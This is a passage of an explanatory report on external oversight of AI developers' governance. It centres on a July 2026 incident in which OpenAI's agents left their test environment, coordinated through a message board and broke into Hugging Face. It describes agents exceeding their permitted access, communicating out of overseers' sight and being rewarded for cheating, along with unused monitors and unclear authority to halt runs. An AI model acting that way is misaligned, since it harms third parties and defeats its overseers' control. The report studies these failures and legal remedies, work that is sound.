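# External Oversight of AI Developers' Governance After Safety Failures: Statutory Audit, Advisory Boards and Progress Reporting

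## The parties, the instruments and the OpenAI case

External oversight of governance means that outsiders check whether an organisation has changed how it makes decisions after a serious failure. Governance covers who in the organisation decides, who can stop a decision, what information reaches them and who answers for the result. The outsider, called the overseer here, may be an auditor acting under a law, a board of independent advisers, or a monitor appointed by a regulator or a court. Often the organisation must also report at intervals on its own repairs. Governments have used such arrangements after accidents and scandals in spaceflight, banking, oil, nuclear power and online platforms.

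The same problem arose in the AI industry in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning they worked through long tasks by themselves with tools. They got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since late May, and the work had continued twice after an alarm.

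### Why outsiders, and what they look at

An organisation knows its own workings better than any outsider does and can start repairs the same day, but it is poorly placed to certify that they are finished. After a governance failure, the people who would certify the fix depend on the reporting lines that failed. Suppose a warning did not reach the leadership in May, and in August the leaders believe that warnings now reach them. Their belief is weak evidence that the fix worked. They cannot tell when a warning has failed to reach them, so they would believe this just as firmly if the fix had not worked.

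A grounded spacecraft or a paused training run also loses money every week. The managers who bear that loss are usually the ones who decide when the pause ends, and this can bias their judgement even if they are honest.

Outsiders also have weaknesses. They need insiders to show them where to look, they may hope for another contract, and they can mistake a tidy procedure for one that works. How well outside oversight works therefore depends heavily on who picked the outsiders, what they are allowed to see and what happens when they find a problem.

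Overseeing governance also differs from testing a model, though discussions of AI safety often blur the two. Testers give a model tasks and study the transcripts and scores to learn, for example, whether it can find security flaws or whether it cheats when a task is impossible. An overseer of governance examines how the company handled the test result: who saw it, how soon, whether they had the authority to stop the work, and why they did or didn't stop it. To find out, the overseer reads alert logs and minutes, interviews the person who was on call, and may run a drill to check whether anyone answers the phone. A company could pass every model test this year and still have nobody with the authority to act if a model fails a test next year.

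### Four instruments

Four arrangements do most of this work, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to put the same four questions to each.

| | Who appoints it | What it may demand | Whom it tells | What follows from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statutory audit**: an examination that a law requires or authorises, against stated criteria | The law names a public audit office, or obliges the organisation to engage a qualified private auditor | The records and explanations that the law covers | The legislature, a regulator or the public, as the law provides | A reported conclusion; the recipient decides whether to act on it |
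| **Advisory board**: a standing or temporary group of outsiders that examines and recommends | Usually the organisation's own head, a minister or a legislature | What its charter grants, which may be no more than the organisation cares to share | Whoever set it up, and sometimes the public | Recommendations, which the organisation can decline |
| **Monitor**: an outsider who checks over months or years that an organisation does what it must | A regulator or court, or the organisation with their approval, under a settlement or order | The documents, staff and sites that the settlement or order covers | The regulator or court, and usually the organisation too | A bad report can lead to penalties, a longer term or a return to court |
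| **Progress report**: a periodic account of how far each required change has come | Nobody; the organisation writes it | Nothing by itself, though the recipient may ask for proof | A named recipient, such as a regulator or a legislative committee | The recipient accepts the account, questions it or rejects it |

In practice the rows overlap. A monitor will usually read the organisation's progress reports and test what they contain, and an auditor may return a year later to do the same. The progress report differs from the other instruments because it is written by the organisation whose word is in doubt. It becomes useful when it follows a remediation plan, which lists the required changes and gives each one an owner, a deadline and a test of completion. Somebody other than the organisation also needs to decide on closure, meaning whether a change is complete and works.

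The last column matters most to anyone designing such an arrangement. An advisory board can give correct advice that changes nothing. An organisation listens to a monitor because a court or regulator backs the monitor, and because ignoring it would breach a settlement the organisation has signed or an order it has received. This backing is called the legal mandate, meaning the statute, order, settlement or contract that gives an overseer its task and powers.

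### Two chains of accountability

A public agency answers to the legislature that funds it. Legislators can't inspect the agency's files themselves, so they rely on a public audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in Britain. The office examines the agency and publishes its findings, and a legislative committee can then call the agency's head to explain in public. This arrangement works largely because the agency neither picks nor pays its auditor, and because the legislators who read the audit can cut the agency's budget or rewrite the law it runs under.

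Accountability starts inside the company, where managers answer to a board and the board answers to the owners. Regulators and courts tend to intervene where a statute gives them authority or after someone suspects a breach. In many countries an outside auditor must check a large company's accounts every year, but this duty covers finances and does not extend to how the company responded to safety warnings.

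OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes two internal safety bodies. The Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's safety leaders, who assess models and safeguards and make recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent, and it may well be independent of management, but the committee is still part of the organisation whose repairs are in question.

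The outer chain is more scattered. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have unique powers to regulate non-profits such as OpenAI, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, and by September 2025 they had spent months reviewing its plans to restructure. After the break-in, Alabama issued a subpoena and some attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These officials act on suspicion, case by case. None of them routinely inspects OpenAI and reports to a body that controls its funding, as an audit office does with a government agency.

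### What happened between May and July 2026

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents in these runs to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal file service, and over the following weeks these notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of unauthorized internet access.

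The next sign came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the file service to leave each other messages and to get through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the file service. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, found that intruders had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and closed the routes it knew about. The leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet understand that a message board existed or what it meant that agents were talking to one another, although colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

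Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

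On 19 July, another alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted responders to investigate further. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials during its own response to the attack. That was how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents online where they shouldn't have been.

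In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the company had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The later chronology is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI's team did find strange activity on its own network, but six days after the break-in ended, and it needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the activity to the break-in. The July statement alone therefore gave too favorable a picture of OpenAI's monitoring.

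### Which failures were failures of governance

Some of the failures were in engineering. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and in some training runs they had been rewarded for cheating. A governance overseer would mostly leave these problems to security and alignment researchers.

The rest concerns people and authority. In late May a team had information that no one acted on. On 27 June staff on call understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. In early July the evaluations restarted while the leaders handling the incident lacked facts that others in the company already had. OpenAI wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Presumably it had been unclear who could stop a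 run.

One failure is a borderline case. OpenAI already had a tool that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it did not run the tool on these evaluations. The company says that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but an alert alone might not have prevented the breach. Staff had received one two weeks before the breach and interpreted it largely correctly, but they had no rule or person to turn it into a halt. OpenAI has since written a rule that, for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

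Outside scrutiny has mostly missed the events of late May, 27 June and 5 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study only 7 to 13 July.

### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

OpenAI's admissions are considerable, but their wording varies slightly between documents. In its blog post of 26 August, the company wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while in its technical report of the same day it wrote that they "could have". The difference may matter in court, because only "should" amounts to an admission that staff ought to have acted.

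A public interest law non-profit sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office refers to a "complete lack of oversight" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Official statements also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office writes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI says the model was for internal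 research and that it never intended to release it.

Much of the dispute is about what it means for a company to know something. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting online. A team did know, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not see the significance. That account is some defence against the charge that the company knowingly let its agents loose, but it is also close to an admission that its governance failed.

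The new safeguards have already faced a disputed test. On 20 September, after they had taken effect, another agent escaped its environment during a training run. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true, either the alert did not count as severe or the 30-minute rule failed in its first publicly known test, and only someone with access to the logs could tell which.

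OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. OpenAI links the assessments to its promises under the voluntary White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors are to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, how models change during training, and how good OpenAI's monitoring and alignment tests are. This work is valuable, and some of it relates to the alarm system. But none of the four has the stated task of finding out why a run continued on 27 June, or whether the person on call today would stop a similar one.

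Other industries have had to answer that kind of question about themselves under outside scrutiny, sometimes backed by law. In some cases this worked. Which conditions made it work, and do AI companies meet them?

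## Finding the legal power to impose oversight

A company can turn away an outsider who has no legal right to be there, or invite one in, choose what to show and end the visit when the questions become awkward. Someone therefore has to establish, soon after a failure, who has the authority to send an outsider in. This is difficult for a private AI company because the strongest powers cover public bodies and banks. Officials who want to oversee an AI developer have to rely on promises or on laws that legislators mostly wrote for other purposes.

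### Public audit offices

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works under Title 31 of the United States Code. It must evaluate a federal programme when either chamber of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and it can start an evaluation on its own initiative. Agencies must give the GAO the records it needs, and the Comptroller General, who heads the office, can sue an agency that refuses. After the GAO makes a recommendation, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. The agency may decline to act on the recommendation, but it must tell Congress.

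The National Audit Act 1983 lets the head of Britain's National Audit Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, choose what to examine and assess how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources. The Act gives the auditors a right to documents and explanations, but bars them from questioning the merits of policy objectives. They may report that a ministry's safety programme failed to meet its aims, but not that the ministry should have had different aims.

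Both offices audit the use of public money, so they rarely reach private firms. The British office can examine certain public bodies outside government departments if more than half of their income comes from public funds. GAO can examine a contractor's records under many federal contracts, but only those directly related to the contract. If a federal agency buys ChatGPT for its staff, GAO might check what the agency paid and what it got, but the alert log from a research run on 27 June is unrelated to that purchase. GAO can subpoena a private party only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. An agency could try to write wider access into its next contract with a developer, but the developer could decline the contract.

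GAO could today examine how federal bodies handled the break-in, for example whether the consumer protection agency had anyone who could read the logs. That audit would be useful for assessing the government but would reveal little about OpenAI. A congressional committee has more power to investigate a private company than GAO, Congress's own auditor, because it can subpoena the company directly. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published in autumn 2026, notes that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation touching on the business interests of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A committee can expose a failure but cannot order the company to fix it. Congress would have to pass a law to have GAO audit a developer from the inside for a year.

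### A regulator that can order an expert report

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives British financial regulators a power that fits the problem much better. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy practice, law firm or consultancy.

The regulator first issues a written notice stating the matter it wants examined. It can appoint an expert itself or require the firm to hire one whom the regulator has nominated or approved. In both cases the firm pays and the expert reports to the regulator. The firm and its service providers must give the expert all the help he or she reasonably requires, and the regulator can seek an injunction if they don't.

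The regulator can use this power on any matter where it could already demand information from the firm, without proving that anyone broke a rule. That makes the power quick to use, and it suits failures of governance, where the facts are often unclear at the start and may never amount to an offence. A regulator could commission a report on why a warning never reached the board, and a second report a year later on whether warnings reach it now. The expert cannot order any changes, but few firms would ignore the report, because the regulator can restrict a firm's business or withdraw its permission to operate.

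Section 166 covers authorised financial firms and companies connected with them. It would apply to an AI developer only if the developer had some financial business of its own, and then only on matters of interest to a financial regulator. Parliament copied the idea in section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to require a skilled person's report on an online service. That Act concerns matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, so it might cover a chatbot but probably not a security test in a research cluster. Extending the power to frontier developers would require a statute that also names a regulator and says which companies it supervises.

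### Consent orders and criminal settlements

American officials more often secure outside oversight of a company by accusing it of breaking the law and then negotiating terms. In a consent order, an agency sets out its accusations and the company accepts binding terms, frequently without admitting anything. Because the company agrees to the terms, they can go well beyond what the law requires of other companies. They may include an outside assessor, regular reports or new duties for the board. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained outside privacy assessments at Facebook this way. A company that breaches an FTC order faces civil penalties for each violation, and the orders usually run for 20 years.

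Prosecutors can use a similar instrument, the deferred prosecution agreement. They file a criminal charge but postpone the case for a few years while the company pays, carries out reforms and sometimes accepts a monitor. They drop the charge if the company meets the terms, and otherwise can prosecute it using facts it has already admitted. Boeing signed such an agreement in 2021 after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. In England and Wales, a judge must first find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate, whereas American judges have far less say over the terms.

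Both instruments need a credible accusation, which would be hard to make in a criminal case. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. OpenAI's agents plainly had no authorisation to enter Hugging Face, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone at the company intended them to. A prosecutor would have to argue that a company can be guilty because of its software's goals, or find a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

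The FTC has an easier task, since a business can deceive consumers under the FTC Act without meaning to, and its inquiry is further along. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, on 14 October 2026 the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation of leading AI companies. A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. If the FTC comes to believe that OpenAI misled its customers, a consent order requiring outside assessments would resemble what it has required of other companies after data breaches.

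Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also allows the agency to order companies to file "annual or special reports" without accusing them of anything. The FTC has mostly used this power to study whole industries. A yearly account from OpenAI of each repair it promised in its August blog post would seem to fit the wording. OpenAI would then have to report its progress to a named recipient and would face daily penalties for not filing. Someone would still have to check the report, because OpenAI would be writing it.

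### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company under it, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments while failing to follow its internal policies, and that its agents entered other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI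 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, this claim requires the state to weigh harm against usefulness, and the state contends that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the damage it could do to other people's systems.

The dispute is partly about information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing, when it had publicly disclosed 27. As IBTimes UK rightly notes, these are OpenAI's own counts of incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information. The lawsuit gives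 the state a stronger way to get information, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The case could show what happened on 27 June even if it never led to a monitor.

The state wants binding orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained unlawfully, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The orders matter more for governance than the penalties, whatever the penalties come to. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could be much larger.

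The accounts by Xinhua, IBTimes UK and Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) don't mention a request for a monitor or an audit. A judge could probably still appoint a monitor. The Unfair Competition Law authorises whatever orders may be necessary to prevent the unfair practice, expressly including the appointment of a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property or a task for the court. In 2017, in litigation over lead paint, a California appeal court accepted a clean-up fund that a receiver was to manage. A judge who orders a company to monitor its agents adequately also has no staff to check whether it does. Without an outside monitor, the state would have to rely on OpenAI's own account or wait for the next break-in. The penalty for intentionally breaching an injunction is only up to $6,000 per violation, with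 each day counted separately if the conduct continues, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat of contempt of court.

As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim. A contested case could take years, which is slow for a company that trains new models every few months. A settlement could come much sooner and could provide for a monitor if the state asked for one.

Private groups are also suing under this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. In 2023 California's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it diverted staff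 time and other resources to respond to the conduct, so the groups can argue that they meet it.

Other states have sued over what ChatGPT tells its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit of 1 June names Altman personally and seeks an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. By mid-November at least eight states had brought similar cases. An order in one of them could also put an outsider into OpenAI, but that person would probably review how the company treats vulnerable users rather than who can halt a training run.

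### What OpenAI had already signed

California already had an agreement with OpenAI about governance when the agents got out. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, and because a charity controlled it, the attorney general could object. His authority came from a state law on the supervision of charitable trusts and assets. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the deal as settling his investigation. The clauses of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that bear on safety or on the state's ability to watch it are these:

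| Clause | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors consider only the mission and leave shareholders' financial interests aside |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee stays with the non-profit. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety actions, and the attorney general receives that contract |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's, may observe all the company's board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get |
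| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to this authority |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to take measures against risks to teenagers and others |
| 17 | The company publishes a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission |
| 18 | Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and more often as needed; members of a non-profit board committee are available twice a year |
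| 19 and 20 | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of four corporate changes and may hire experts to review them at the non-profit's expense |

Clause 18 comes closest to standing oversight. OpenAI must help set an agenda for the meetings and provide timely information about its operations, so the attorney general could have raised the May and June warnings as soon as he heard of them. But the clause does not give him a right to read the logs, and nothing in the memorandum requires OpenAI to tell him about a safety incident.

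Clause 20 of the memorandum lets the state bring in experts at the non-profit's expense, but only for the four changes that require notice: a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of the non-profit's rights over the company, and a move of headquarters out of California. Oddly, the memorandum provides for no experts if OpenAI's agents break into another company. Adding serious safety incidents to the list would be a small change to the text and probably the easiest fix available in this area, although OpenAI would have to agree to it.

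Clause 11 also fits the July failure less well than it seems. Its strongest example is halting a release, but the trouble came from research models in training and testing, most of which OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's general authority extends to model development, so it could presumably have stopped those runs, but only if someone had told its part-time directors in time.

The memorandum has legal force. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, the term has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. Yet neither claim in the November lawsuit is for breach of the memorandum, possibly because most of its safety clauses describe who holds authority and not how well they must use it. A committee that had the power to stop a run but never heard about it has not clearly breached those clauses.

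Delaware, where OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated, obtained much the same structure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's powers, the separate chair and advance notice of significant governance changes.

A year on, *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met the minimum on board membership and little more. The memorandum required one further director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, which makes two such directors out of 11. The reviewers overstate the memorandum when they write that it obliges the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly. Clause 13 entitles the non-profit to the staff and resources it reasonably needs from the company, but no clause sets a level of staffing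 or resources for the committee. Their complaint is really that the memorandum should have set one, which seems right. The Economic Security Project and its allies in the coalition EyesOnOpenAI have asked Bonta to revisit the deal.

An attorney general has the most bargaining power over a deal like OpenAI's just before approving it. Bonta kept some afterwards because he relied on the accuracy of OpenAI's information and reserved all his rights. A company that isn't controlled by a charity, such as Google or Meta, gives an attorney general no comparable opportunity.

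### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act contains the only powers here that legislators designed for companies like OpenAI. The European Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the break-in ended. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, who have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

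Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If this is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then allows it to ask the provider to comply, to add safeguards where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a provider that refuses information, access or measures can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

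These are powers over models, and applying them to governance takes some argument. Article 55 helps because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A company whose staff cannot tell who may stop a dangerous run is arguably failing to reduce risk, so the Commission could ask for its alert logs and escalation rules. The most useful provision may be the one in Article 93 that lets a provider offer commitments and the Commission make them binding. The Act does not mention monitors, but a provider could offer to accept one. In competition cases, the Commission has long accepted commitments that an outside trustee checks.

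The difficulty is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could cover much of what went wrong in July. CBS News reports that the disclosed incident involved two models, one of which was not released to the public. The Commission would have a stronger claim to authority over the other if OpenAI offered it in the Union. The Act may give the Commission no authority over agents running on a model that is never released, even though such a model can do damage outside the laboratory. Closing that gap would require an amendment, or at least a court that reads the exclusion narrowly.

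### The White House Accord

The last route needs no law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An analysis in the National Law Review sets out its four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems. An external auditor or evaluator should make the same checks, and an independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings and ensure that problems are fixed.

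The Accord's text addresses the July failure more directly than either the memorandum or the AI Act, because it covers training and mentions that models might hack into systems. But Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it is not legally binding. It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The company picks and pays the auditor, and the Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

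On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

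The auditor awkwardly arrives a month before the standards it would audit against. This may not matter much if the auditor spends January learning how the company works, but it would if the first reports came out quickly and compared the controls with whatever the company already did. The dates have not changed the Accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which still described the Accord as nonbinding.

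A voluntary promise can gain some legal weight once a company makes it publicly. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could call that deception. California already takes this approach to OpenAI's earlier assurances in its first claim. The approach helps less when a promise is worded vaguely, as with "will aim to."

### What could work now

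If an American developer had a safety failure today, the FTC could order reports almost at once, and OpenAI is also obliged to meet with California's attorney general. A monitor with legal backing would most likely come out of a settlement, either with the FTC or in California's lawsuit. Unlike their British counterparts, American officials cannot commission an expert report on suspicion, before anything is proved. A new law would be most useful if it filled this gap. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act instead write audit duties for AI developers into statute. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has written to California's governor in favour of adding independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law.

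| Route | Who can start it | What it can require | Whom it binds | What backs it | Use against an AI developer today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit office | The office; in the US also Congress | Records, explanations and a public report | Public bodies, and some contractors for contract records | Courts for access; legislators' control of budgets | Only around public contracts; more needs new law |
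| Section 166 report | UK financial regulators | An approved expert's report at the firm's cost | Authorised financial firms and connected companies | Injunction; power over the firm's permission to operate | Needs new law and a regulator for AI |
| FTC report order | The FTC | Annual or special written reports | Most businesses in US commerce | Courts and daily penalties | Available |
| Consent order | An agency, with the company's agreement | Assessors, reports, new board duties | The company that signs | Civil penalties | Available if the FTC inquiry supports an accusation |
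| Criminal settlement | Prosecutors, with the company's agreement | Reforms, payments, sometimes a monitor | The company that signs | Revival of the prosecution | Possible, but intent is hard to prove |
| Court injunction | A state attorney general, or private plaintiffs with a loss | An end to the practice; possibly a receiver or monitor | The defendants | Penalties and contempt of court | California's case is pending |
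| Condition on corporate form | An attorney general who supervises charities | Board structure, meetings, notice of changes | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | In force, without a right to inspect after an incident |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Information, model access, safeguards, withdrawal | Providers of models on the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Available, but doubtful for models still in internal testing |
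| White House Accord | The companies themselves | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | Nobody in law | Reputation, and perhaps deception law | Under way; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

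## Establishing what failed before oversight begins

It would usually be too early to send an overseer into a company the day after a failure, even if an official had the legal power to do so. An auditor compares what is happening with criteria for what ought to be happening, and after a failure those criteria have to come from an account of what went wrong. Without such an account, the auditor will probably fall back on the company's own procedures, and may find that staff follow them faithfully, including the ones that failed.

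On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run did not need to stop. If they lacked the authority to stop it, OpenAI needs a new rule, and an auditor would check that the rule exists and that staff use it. If they had the authority but misjudged the danger, they need training, and an auditor would watch an exercise. If they understood the danger but were reluctant to delay colleagues waiting for results, neither a rule nor training would help much. OpenAI has not published anything that shows which explanation is right.

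The overseer and the company therefore need to work from the same account, even if the company disputes parts of it. Producing one takes five steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because rebuilding it can erase the record of how it broke.
2. Fix the scope in writing, including the dates, the questions and whose decisions the investigators may examine.
3. Interview staff, and protect them from punishment for what they admit. A log can show that someone let a run continue, but usually only that person can explain why.
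4. Separate the immediate cause, the defect or act that set off the accident, from the organisational causes, the standing arrangements that made it likely or let it continue.
5. Turn each finding into a recommendation that an outsider can test.

### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. About ninety minutes after controllers lost contact, NASA activated an investigation board under a plan it had adopted after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

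The plan called the board external, but at first it had close ties to NASA. The agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, chose the board's chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman. NASA officials handled its administration, and its lawyer came from a NASA research centre. The members objected within a week, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). They wanted their own staff, budget and records, and wanted Gehman to appoint any further members. They also insisted on releasing the report to NASA, Congress, the White House, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time. O'Keefe signed a new charter on 18 February, after three drafts. He cooperated fully, though refusing would have been hard with the shuttles grounded and Congress watching.

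NASA had locked the door of Mission Control while staff copied the flight data and gave statements. Nobody could release impounded material without Gehman's approval. On 25 February he asked O'Keefe to take the senior managers who had prepared and run the flight off the investigation, and O'Keefe reassigned several people. The board also moved its files from a NASA database to a server that the Justice Department had set up. Investigators sent NASA more than 600 written requests, each signed by a board member who then decided whether the answer was good enough.

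The board still depended on NASA in some ways. The director of a NASA centre had a vote, NASA administered the money that paid several members, and its engineers did much of the technical work. To compensate, the board had its own team, which advised on which NASA analyses needed checking and ran separate tests. The investigation took nearly seven months and about 120 investigators, according to the summary in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (Gehman, Barry and colleagues, 2003).

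The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Its members thought many investigations stop at the part that broke and the person nearest to it. Managers then replace the part, retrain the person and wrongly believe they have solved the problem.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers studied the foam strike. They had the right expertise but a vague charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this the main reason communication was so poor. OpenAI's incident leaders were similarly cut off from what their colleagues knew in early July. The board also found that NASA's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, although NASA had told it that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem".

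The board's comparison is a judgement, because nobody can measure how much of the accident was due to foam and how much to management. It is persuasive mainly because investigators had found similar weaknesses at NASA 17 years earlier and the agency had not fixed them.

### How the board worded its main recommendation

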